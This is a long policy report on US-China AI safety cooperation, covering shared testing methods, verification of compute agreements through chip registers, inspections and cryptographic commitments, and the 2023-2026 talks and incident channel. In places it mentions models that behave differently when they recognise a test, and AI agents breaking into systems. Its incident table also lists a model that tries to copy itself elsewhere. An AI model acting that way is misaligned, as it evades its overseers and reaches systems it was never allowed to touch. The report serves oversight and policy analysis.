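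Much of what testers need to agree on is harmless to share. Suppose a model completes a hacking task in 10% of its attempts. Given ten independent attempts, it will succeed at least once about 65% of the time. One institute could truthfully report 10% and another 65% for the same model. Institutes could prevent this confusion by agreeing to give the model ten attempts and report both figures, and this wouldn't help anyone build a better model.

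Elicitation, or getting a model to perform at its best, is more sensitive. Testers need it because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which markedly improved its results on many tasks. Some developers later built that instruction into their products. A tester who shares a new technique like this may be helping a rival improve its models. Governments could share the rest of their testing methods and leave out any elicitation techniques that aren't already public.

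Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, speaking at the same Brookings event as Chan, suggested exchanges on testing for loss of control and on models that behave differently when they recognise a test. These look like good subjects, since a country gains little military advantage from learning that its own model behaves differently during tests. But publishing the details could spoil the tests, because developers train models on text from the internet, which may include any test that has appeared there. Testers could avoid this by publishing the general method and writing new questions each time.

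### A test set for weapons knowledge

A set of questions about biological or chemical weapons is much more dangerous to share. With its answers, it could serve as a partial manual. Even without them, the questions show which steps government experts think are hardest and how much those experts know. A state that wanted a model good at designing weapons could also use the set to measure its progress. The set would go to the other government's testers, but thieves might steal it from them.

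Researchers have published safer substitutes, such as the WMDP benchmark, which Nathaniel Li and colleagues released in 2024. It contains more than 3,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need, and experts removed the most sensitive material before release. A high score therefore justifies further tests but does not prove that a model could help to build a weapon.

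Rivals could also run a test without seeing each other's secrets by using a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's owner can't read. One government loads its encrypted questions, a developer loads its encrypted model, and only the score comes out. Early trials cited by Bucknall and colleagues suggest that such a system can keep test questions private. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a section on secure infrastructure for evaluations. But both sides would have to trust whoever made the processor, and Beijing might not trust an American one. A developer could also learn from the scores by submitting many versions of its model. Testers could limit this by allowing few attempts and reporting only whether the model crossed a danger threshold.

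The United States may not need Chinese help with such tests, because it can download Chinese open-weight models and test them with its own secret questions. China can't do the same with the leading American models, which aren't open-weight. Each government could still tell the other that a particular model had crossed a threshold. That would convey most of the useful warning without revealing the questions, so it's hard to see what would justify sharing the test set itself.

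### What scientists already do together

Scientists have gone further than governments in discussing these risks, often through Track 2 dialogues, in which experts from different countries meet without speaking for their governments. The best known in this field are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists four meetings, in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. The Shanghai meeting included Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, and Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists.

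The Beijing statement proposed red lines, including a ban on developing systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval. In Venice, the scientists called AI safety a global public good. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, they wanted developers to show their own governments that their systems wouldn't cross the red lines. They also asked states to support independent research on verification (IDAIS, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, 2024).

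Such statements reveal opinions and almost no technical information, so they are among the safest forms of cooperation. They are weak evidence of what governments would accept, because scientists who worry about extreme risks are more likely to attend.

The Singapore document of July 2026 had a wider group of contributors, including people from Huawei, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research academy under China's industry ministry, the British, South Korean and Japanese government institutes, and the EU's AI Office. Official American support for such work has weakened. The United States and China were among 30 countries that took part in an international scientific report on AI risks in 2024. Two years later, the United States commented on drafts of a new edition but declined to sign it. The report's chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, confirmed this in a remark quoted in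 *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (equitablefutures, 2026).

Joint testing has mostly taken place between friendly countries. In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes together tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release, and an international network of such institutes, which didn't include China, ran a pilot test using the testing tools Inspect and Moonshot.

Ordinary research papers are a much larger channel. Researchers in China and the United States co-wrote more than 46,000 AI papers in the decade to early 2025, according to The National's *Chart of the week* (2025). Bucknall and colleagues found that China was the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers from 2017 until their data end in 2022, though most American safety papers had no foreign co-authors. In the related field of AI bias, *Whose fairness?* (2026) counts only 13 joint US-Chinese papers and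 29 US-British ones.

American and Chinese researchers are collaborating less on AI. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analyzed 1.4 million publications and found that US-Chinese partnership in AI peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links a fall in international machine-learning papers between 2020 and 2024 to fewer joint papers by Chinese and American researchers. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) finds that the two countries have also drifted apart in whose work they cite, and that Britain and Germany have moved closer only to the United States and developing countries only to China.

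### Has joint research helped China's army and police?

Some research ties have helped people they shouldn't have. In 2019 the New York Times reported that Kenneth Kidd, a Yale geneticist, had shared DNA samples with Chinese police scientists, who used them in work on telling Uyghurs apart from other groups. Kidd said he had thought the scientists were following normal rules on consent. They belonged to the police forensics institute that the Biden administration later took off its blacklist. Also in 2019, the Financial Times reported that Microsoft's Beijing laboratory had written AI papers with a university run by the Chinese military, some of them on analysing faces.

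Larger counts suggest that such contacts are common but are less useful for judging the harm. In September 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP identified about 1,400 papers from the previous two years that came from Pentagon-funded projects with Chinese partners. More than half involved institutions tied to China's defence industry. The papers covered many sciences besides AI. The Chinese army can read any published paper, so a joint paper is mainly a sign that the researchers may also have shared unpublished material, such as data, code or practical advice.

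Knowledge has also flowed from China to the United States. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory introduced deep residual networks, which made it possible to train neural networks with many more layers. American companies adopted the design, as did makers of face-recognition systems. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (2024) reports that joint papers are more influential, though this may partly be because strong researchers find it easier to attract partners abroad.

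Cutting ties also harms the United States. The China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that began under the first Trump administration, ended up mainly targeting scholars of Chinese heritage. A professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that it had become very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of top AI researchers working in the United States fell from 46.4% to 34.2%, while China's rose from 27.1% to 40.6%, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. Suspicion of Chinese scholars is probably only one cause, since Chinese companies and universities have also become much better places to work.

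Most proposals for screening look at the partner, the subject or both. Universities commonly ask researchers to check a partner's military links, consult sanctions lists and find out whether export controls cover their work. Since 2024, Canada has gone further by refusing federal grants for research that advances certain sensitive technologies, including AI, if anyone on the team has current ties to one of about 100 named institutions, most of them Chinese. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a broader ban on funding scientists who work with institutions linked to hostile states, but Congress left it out of the final defence bill. Brookings favours weighing the risks and benefits of each project, which is more precise but requires universities to have people who understand both the science and the Chinese institutions.

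Lists are easier to apply but also to misapply. In March 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference run by a foundation in San Diego, announced that it would reject papers from institutions under US sanctions, but its handbook linked to a far broader list than the law required. The organisers apologised and reversed the rule four days later, blaming a misunderstanding with their lawyers. By then Chinese scientific bodies had called for a boycott, and the China Association for Science and Technology still refused to count papers accepted there that year as academic achievements.

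A ban based only on who the partner is would be particularly harmful to AI security. The United States has blacklisted Huawei since 2019, yet many Chinese models run on Huawei's chips, and its engineers may be among the first to see a model misbehave. A better rule would let Western researchers discuss accident prevention with Huawei's engineers in public, but not share unpublished code or data with them. It could also bar joint work on face recognition with any Chinese partner, blacklisted or not.

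## How could promises be checked without trust?

Rivals can share a safety method at little risk and still not know whether the other side uses it. American sceptics doubt that China would keep a promise to use it, and Chinese officials have their own reasons to doubt Washington.

### Grounds for distrust

In *Cooperate or Compete?* (Force Distance Times, 2024), Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, senior fellows at FDD, argue against relying on Beijing's word. In 2006 China signed an agreement that put a reactor from the American company Westinghouse at the centre of its nuclear power programme. Over the next decade, groups tied to the Chinese government stole technical and design data from Westinghouse, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. China also voted for UN sanctions on North Korea and says it enforces them. In 2022 the G7, the EU and three other countries asked China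 to stop helping sanctioned petroleum products reach North Korea, without success. De la Bruyère and Picarsic expect Beijing to trade promises about AI safety for looser technology controls, break the promises and then ask for more.

The sanctions are the more relevant case, because China had accepted a specific obligation. The Westinghouse theft mainly shows the danger of handing over technology, and an inspection agreement needn't involve doing that. China's record looks better where inspectors can check it. It has hosted hundreds of international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although the US State Department still has doubts about some Chinese military research.

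Chinese officials complain that Washington changes course without warning. On 17 November 2026, the day after the new American chip rule, a foreign ministry spokesman said it went against "common understandings" between the two countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the two leaders' consensus, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In these statements, neither ministry named a specific promise that the rule broke, so the complaints are fairly weak evidence of bad faith by Washington.

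Iran is a stronger example because Trump left the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether an AI agreement would outlast the president who signed it. Inspectors can report that a government is keeping its promise, and perhaps warn when it stops, but they can't make the government keep it.

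### What inspectors would have to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Suppose Northland promises to test every very large model before releasing it. Southland would need to confirm that Northland trained its declared models as it says, and that the test results are real. It would also need to account for the rest of the computing done in Northland's known data centres, and check that there are no secret ones. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, which excludes most universities and small companies.

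Checking for secret sites is the hardest part. A government can prove that it has a powerful model by demonstrating it, but it has no similar way to prove that it isn't hiding a laboratory. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that a finite supply of chips makes the check easier. The more chips a country can account for, the fewer it could be using in secret.

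Openness can also make a state less secure. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned to attack his regime. An AI data centre may serve an army or an intelligence agency, so even a government that was keeping its promises might refuse to let a rival's experts inspect it.

### Counting chips at the factory

Few companies make advanced chips and their memory, so inspectors could count new chips where they are made. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a system that would follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a registered data centre. The register's total, which is the existing stock plus new production minus scrapped chips, should match what inspectors find in the data centres.

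A chip could also help confirm its own location. A server sends it a question that only that chip can answer and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers together can narrow the location down to a region. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method depends on the chip protecting the secret key it uses to answer, and current chips weren't designed to protect that key against a well-equipped government. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, study checks on the location, owner and use of exported chips that the United States could introduce in about a year. They suggest that the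 same checks could later help monitor an international agreement.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to count. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Most of those probably belong to ordinary businesses. Epoch had found where just 15% of the total were housed, though it had looked only for the largest sites.

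China's own chip production is also hard to verify. Outside estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four, so American inspectors would need access to Chinese factories to start with a reliable number. Chinese inspectors would want the same access to TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory, and even deciding who should invite them could hold up a treaty. Inspectors will also have more to check as China builds more of its own supply chain. Ansari warns that the few companies that dominate chipmaking may lose that position before the more advanced checking methods are ready.

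### How a good count goes bad

A small example shows how quickly a chip count can lose its value. Southland has a million AI chips and promises not to train any model above a certain level of ability. Reaching that level takes 10 million chip-days of computing, for instance 100,000 chips running for 100 days. Northland's inspectors watch every registered chip, but some chips were never registered. The table shows how long the unregistered chips, all working together, would need for one forbidden training run. It assumes that better algorithms halve the computing needed every eight months, the estimate Egan uses.

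| Uncounted chips | At the start | After 8 months | After 16 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (0.5%) | 2,000 days | 1,000 days | 500 days | 250 days |
| 20,000 (2%) | 500 days | 250 days | 125 days | 63 days |
| 50,000 (5%) | 200 days | 100 days | 50 days | 25 days |

With 20,000 uncounted chips, the run would at first take well over a year, which gives Northland time to find the site or hear about it from an informant. Two years later, the run would take about two months, even though the register would be just as accurate.

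If Northland needs 200 days to find a hidden site, it can tolerate 50,000 uncounted chips at the start. After two years it can tolerate only 6,250, or about 0.6% of Southland's stock, and few governments count anything that accurately.

The example is harsh because chips scattered among many owners can't easily work together, but generous because it leaves out that each new chip does more work than the last. Algorithms may also improve faster or slower than it assumes. If the treaty limited computing instead of ability, the limit would have to fall every few months, or Southland could train better and better models without breaking it. A falling limit would eventually cover ordinary companies, and inspectors would have many more sites to visit.

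### Watching from outside

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. A site with about 10,000 H100 chips uses roughly 10 megawatts and usually has large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one in its sample. They acknowledge that the threshold comes from this one analysis, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

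Smaller sites look more like hospitals, hotels or offices. If a government deliberately hides a site, Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out that satellites would miss it even at 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think a site near the upper end would be difficult to conceal. So satellites might well miss the 6,250 chips in the example.

Electricity records could also help inspectors find data centres, which use a lot of power around the clock, while most offices use much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines also use a lot around the clock, and American officials have identified 137 of them in the United States alone. Inspectors would also need records from the other country's power companies, so this method, unlike satellite imagery, depends on cooperation.

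### Sending inspectors

Inspectors could enter data centres, count the chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) judges that this could begin almost immediately with existing technology, perhaps under rules like those of the START nuclear treaties. MIRI, a research institute in California, campaigns for an international halt to the development of the most powerful AI, so it has a reason to be optimistic about enforcement. But Ansari also rates inspection as ready to use. However, inspections require many people, and a visit reveals little about what the chips do afterwards.

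Inspections of declared sites won't find undeclared ones, so some treaties let members demand a visit wherever they suspect cheating. The Chemical Weapons Convention has such a rule, but no member used it in the treaty's first 25 years. AMC (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, says governments tend not to demand these visits when the suspect has a powerful protector. It proposes that unusual data from power grids or chip sales automatically trigger an inspection. Governments would then not have to accuse anyone, although a great power could still refuse entry.

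The choice of inspectors matters too. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues find that the number of parties to an arms-control agreement best predicts the kind of inspection it uses. For AI, they recommend starting with two-country agreements under which governments oversee laboratories, and preparing an international body for later. That seems sensible for the United States and China, because a new body with dozens of members could take years to set up.

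### Recording what the chips do

A registered chip can still do forbidden work. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering users' questions usually requires much less. Power use and network traffic can therefore help inspectors tell training from other work. Ansari reports that one set of programs recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. But the computers' owners were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested such programs against an owner trying to fool them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) raises the same concern about disguised work.

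A meter inside each chip could record more. Nvidia's H100 already counts its calculations, but engineers built the counters to find faults, and the counters could be unreliable if the chip's owner is hostile. Chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop a secure meter, by an estimate Ansari cites, and another four years to get it into enough data centres. If work began at the end of 2026, enough data centres would have the meter some time between 2032 and 2034.

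China may also see little reason to trust an American meter. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed location tracking for exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied there were any.

Harack and colleagues prefer separate recording devices attached to the network between chips. These don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two countries could build them together in an older plant, or take samples apart to look for hidden functions. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install the devices after as little as several months of concentrated work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines one such device, which would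 capture a data centre's traffic for later checking. But Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around such devices until researchers solve several open problems. Several months is probably enough for a trial in one data centre, but not for a system on which a government would stake its security.

### Proving compliance without revealing the model

Any recording may contain the model, which its owner wants to keep secret. One way around this is a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters calculated from a file. The string doesn't reveal the file, but even a tiny change to the file would produce a different string.

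Suppose Southland wants to show that it trained a model within the agreed limits. During training, its computers regularly save copies of the model's parameters and calculate a commitment for each. Southland gives Northland the commitments and keeps the copies. Later, Northland picks some stages of training at random. Southland loads the saved copies, data and code for those stages into a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard together. The computers there confirm that the files match the commitments, repeat those stages and compare the results. Northland learns only whether the record passed.

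Northland can check a random sample of stages instead of repeating the whole training run. If Southland had falsified 5% of the stages, one random check would catch the fraud only 5% of the time, but 60 checks would catch it about 95% of the time. Southland can't safely change its records afterwards, because it handed over the commitments before it knew which stages Northland would choose.

A purely mathematical proof could in principle replace the neutral data centre, but producing one takes far too much computing for models of this size. Repeating a stage is also difficult, because AI chips can produce slightly different results each time and engineers have to decide how much difference to accept. The neutral data centre would also be one of the world's most tempting targets for spies. Even a perfect proof would cover only the training that Southland had declared, so the chip count still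 matters.

Baker and colleagues also recommend staff interviews, whistleblower protection and ordinary intelligence work, none of which requires new technology. The table combines the estimates above with Ansari's ratings.

| Method | What it can establish | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence | Possible violations of any kind | In use now, with unpredictable results |
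| Inspections | What is at a known site | Ready now |
| Satellites and power records | Where large sites are | Ready for sites above about 10 megawatts |
| Chip register and location checks | Where registered chips are | About a year for simple versions |
| Network recorders | What data passes between chips | Outline designs; months to years of work |
| Secure meters inside chips | How much computing each chip does | Five to eight years |
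| Proofs of training | How a declared model was made | Early research |

Ansari observes that the verification methods that would help a treaty most are the least mature. A government could start with those that are ready, but they reveal far more about where chips are than about how people use them.

### What nuclear inspectors have that AI inspectors lack

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks each country's declared uranium and plutonium against its own measurements. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for one bomb. That amount stays fixed, while the computing power needed to train an AI model of a given ability halves about every eight months. Nuclear work also leaves tiny radioactive traces that inspectors can collect on a cloth, but training a forbidden model leaves no such trace on a chip.

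Inspectors checking an AI agreement would have some advantages, though, because chips carry serial numbers and come from very few factories. Under the 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors lived beside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. A similar arrangement at chip-packaging plants would be intrusive, but it wouldn't require any inspector to see a model.

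That treaty wasn't foolproof either. The American secretary of state, George Shultz, told senators in 1988 that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but argued that several layers of checks were enough. Having no checks can be much worse. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, partly because the great powers didn't expect secret violations to threaten them seriously, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme after signing it.

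Rivals can test their equipment before they agree on limits. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare methods for enforcing a limit that their governments had signed in 1974 but not yet ratified. The limit came into force in 1990. Brundage and Werner suggest this as a model for AI. Two rivals could begin with one unimportant data centre each and invite the other's engineers to try to fool the monitors. Chinese and Western researchers have begun to study the options together, for example in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026).

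### Which promises can governments check?

A limit on training is the best candidate for verification among the demanding promises. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that governments couldn't yet verify rules about the computing inside data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the technology, for example that countries could spread training across many small sites. They also assumed that governments would want to succeed, but governments showed little sign of serious effort in the following year. Until governments can verify rules about computing, inspectors could check a cruder promise, such as a limit on the number of chips at each registered site.

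A promise to test models before release is easier to check for open-weight models, because a foreign government can use a cryptographic commitment to confirm that the published model is the one the developer tested. For closed models, the government would need something like the neutral data centre. It could confirm that a test took place, but it would still have to judge whether the test was any good.

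A rule on human control of weapons is much harder to check. Harack and colleagues call the prospects "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of work. Armies don't want rivals examining their weapons, and an inspector who approved a drone's software wouldn't know what a later update had changed. To check the Shenzhen promise, each army could keep sealed records of who approved each attack and how long they took, hand over the commitments at once, and open the records after the conflict. The same records could be used to check a rule about minimum review time. But they couldn't show whether the officer had understood the decision, and they would be opened too late to prevent an accidental war.

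Countries can only partly check whether others are meeting a duty to report incidents. No inspector can confirm that a country has had no accidents, but some accidents can be detected from abroad. The Soviet Union tried to hide the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986 until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. That September, governments adopted a convention requiring them to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. An AI agent that breaks into foreign computers may also leave traces, and the victim's government could check whether a warning had come through the incident channel. An accident that stays inside a Chinese or American laboratory would leave no such evidence, so the other country would probably learn about it only from a whistleblower, a spy or the laboratory's own government.

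## What have official talks produced so far?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had promised to discuss AI regularly and to warn each other of serious incidents. According to the United States, they had also agreed that humans must take part in major military decisions. Neither government had announced a signed agreement on any of this. Each side published its own account of most of their meetings, and the accounts don't always match.

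| Date and place | Outcome | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023, near San Francisco | Agreement to hold official AI talks | Both |
| May 2024, Geneva | One meeting, no joint statement | Both |
| November 2024, Lima | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Both |
| May 2026, Beijing | Agreement to hold a new dialogue | China formally, American officials in interviews |
| September 2026, Washington | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | Both |
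| September 2026, Washington | A promise to sign a memorandum on military crises | China |
| September 2026, Washington | Use of the term "super intelligence" | United States |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Humans take part in major military decisions | United States |

### From Bletchley to Lima

At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU endorsed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The countries included the United States, China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration committed them to little beyond further work together. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading companies on plans to test new models.

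Two weeks later Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments should talk about AI. Fudan University traces the present dialogue to that meeting. The first talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and went badly, partly because the two governments sent different kinds of people. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) describes the Americans as technical experts who wanted a detailed discussion of extreme risks, and the Chinese as foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls.

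According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side of the meeting. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, supported by the science ministry and the internet regulator. This choice of agencies also suggests that China treated the meeting as one more way to steady relations with Washington, much as it had treated climate talks. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about chip controls, and both described the conversation politely afterwards.

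The two governments found it easier to support each other at the United Nations. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI skills. Each country co-sponsored the other's text, and neither resolution went to a vote. Both covered only non-military AI and created no legal duties, so supporting them committed neither government to much.

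The Lima statement of November 2024, on human control of nuclear weapons, was more specific, and both the Chinese and American governments included it in their accounts of the meeting. That matters if the commitment is later disputed, because neither government can easily say that the other made it up.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump's return to office in 2025 interrupted the talks, and for more than a year the two governments treated AI mainly as a dispute over chips. China was the first to announce a result from his May 2026 visit to Beijing. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

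The White House had made no formal announcement by then. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about guardrails, but that it was hard to propose them "when we are competing with each other". He then said he wanted some. Bessent was more definite, promising a protocol on non-state actors. Lim and Kok write that the leaders discussed a dialogue in May but did not formalise it. Their account fits the American behaviour better than the Chinese announcement does.

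Bessent's protocol made slow progress. Four months later, he said he still hoped to begin discussing protocols with China on runaway agents and non-state actors, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* in the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報財經新聞.

### Washington, September 2026

Xi's state visit to Washington came at an awkward time for cooperation. On 8 September, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American models through distillation, probably with their government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless. That month, several leaders of American AI companies called for tighter regulation of the most advanced models. Trump dismissed the fear of human extinction from AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state media called warnings by Anthropic's Dario Amodei fearmongering meant to help America, according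 to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*.

Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the two governments had established an AI dialogue and that the United States had proposed a system for the two to notify each other of incidents. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), which reprints Xinhua's report, has one sentence on AI, after three paragraphs on trade, and does not mention notifications. China may not have accepted the proposal yet.

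It had accepted by the end of the summit, and the two governments published their terms within a day of each other. The White House wrote that they had "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue, which would next meet "by November 2026", and had agreed to set up a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese State Council wrote that they had agreed to establish an AI Dialogue, which would next meet "in November 2026", and to set up a channel for "AI incidents".

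Most of these differences are small, but the one in the name could matter later. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese government kept writing "AI". Trump uses the two terms interchangeably, so for now the channel's scope is probably the same in both versions. But a later American official who wanted to avoid disclosing an embarrassing accident could read "super intelligence" in its usual, narrower sense and argue that the promise didn't cover an ordinary AI agent.

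Both governments said the dialogue would cover "risks and benefits". China could reasonably take this phrase to include access to chips, since countries need chips to get many of the benefits. The talks could then stall over chip access, as the Geneva talks did.

The military outcome was vaguer. China's foreign ministry said the two sides had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The ministry gave few details, and either side could still delay signing. The White House was more specific about coal, saying China would buy at least 10 million tonnes from the United States in 2027 and 2028. Two pandas would also go to an American zoo, ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports.

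Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, saw more value in the summit. He thought its emphasis on regular contact between officials was an attempt to make good relations outlast the friendship between the two leaders. That hope is reasonable, but it depends on the officials meeting.

### Did the November round take place?

It is unclear whether they did. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. On 10 November he told his New York audience that AI would be a main subject of talks in Shenzhen, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026), a Chinese report on the speech. A week later the governments still had not announced a separate date for the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

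Xinhua's official account and Bessent's later description of Shenzhen both cover the leaders' conversation on 19 November, and neither mentions a separate session of AI officials. The governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the November exchange, or officials may have met without publicity. If only the leaders talked, the dialogue has not yet given technical experts the chance to talk, which Singer considers its main purpose.

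### The Shenzhen military pledge

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed on the military use of AI, and called this one of the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne reports that he described the agreement in three ways. He first said humans should be involved "in any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and finally that no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

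The three rules would allow different things. Many warships carry guns that can automatically detect and shoot down incoming missiles, because a sailor would react too slowly. If such a gun used AI, the first rule would forbid its automatic mode. The second might allow it, depending on whether shooting down a missile counts as a "major" action. The third would easily allow it, and would also let a drone choose its own targets once a general had ordered the attack. The third rule would be the easiest for either army to accept, because commanders already order major operations themselves.

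Xinhua reported an agreement to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship, but no military agreement. Xi called for future action to keep AI under human control, and he was referring to AI in general. Xinhua also quoted Trump as asking for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence", so the state news agency was willing to use that last term when quoting him.

Nothing in the Chinese account contradicts Bessent's. Xi may have readily agreed to a general remark about human control, and Bessent may have made that agreement sound firmer than it was. Beijing may also prefer not to publish promises about its armed forces. Either way, the pledge is weaker than the Lima statement, which both governments put in writing.

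Existing policies leave room for disagreement about how much human control autonomous weapons need. A 2023 Pentagon directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can mean judgment by the people who design and deploy a weapon, well before it fires. In a 2022 paper for UN talks, China considered autonomous weapons unacceptable if they were lethal, operated without any human intervention, killed indiscriminately, learned beyond human expectations and could not be switched off. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban would restrict almost nobody.

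Russia is also missing from the pledge as Bessent described it. Trump and Xi joined Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen for the first summit of the three countries' leaders, according to NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026). A pledge that doesn't cover Russia and its nuclear arsenal fails to address much of the danger of accidental war.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Bessent's officials had left tariff cuts and the trade truce for that meeting, so there will be less time to discuss AI.

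### How would the incident channel work?

The incident channel is the most practical result of the 2026 talks, because it could prevent a specific misunderstanding. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it could be the first US-China mechanism aimed at AI crises, and that the two sides need only accept that they share some weaknesses, without first trusting each other. But the channel also needs procedures, and as of mid-November the governments had not publicly explained who would staff it, what would count as an incident, or what should follow a warning.

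In September, Bessent described the trigger for a call as an incident that could threaten national security. In November, he described it as a serious incident involving a country's own models. A break-in at a private company might be serious without threatening national security, so the choice of definition affects how often officials would have to call.

Governments have addressed a similar problem for diseases. Under the World Health Organization's 2005 rules, officials who detect an outbreak ask whether its effect on public health is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it could lead to limits on travel or trade. If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must report the outbreak within 24 hours. The table adapts the questions to AI, using two real incidents from 2026 and two invented ones. The adapted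 questions are only an illustration, and neither government has proposed them.

| Incident | Serious damage? | Unexpected? | Could reach other countries? | Could look like an attack? | Warning due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model enters closed parts of an Australian health statistics site | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
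| A laboratory's model tries to copy itself elsewhere and fails | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Criminals use a Chinese open-weight model to shut an American hospital | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The threshold is hard to set. The rule would require a warning about the case in Australia, even though OpenAI found no evidence that its model had opened any patient's records. A model's failed attempt to copy itself would stay secret, but it might be the earliest sign of a much worse accident. Negotiators could lower the threshold to one "yes", but officials would receive so many warnings that they might stop reading them carefully.

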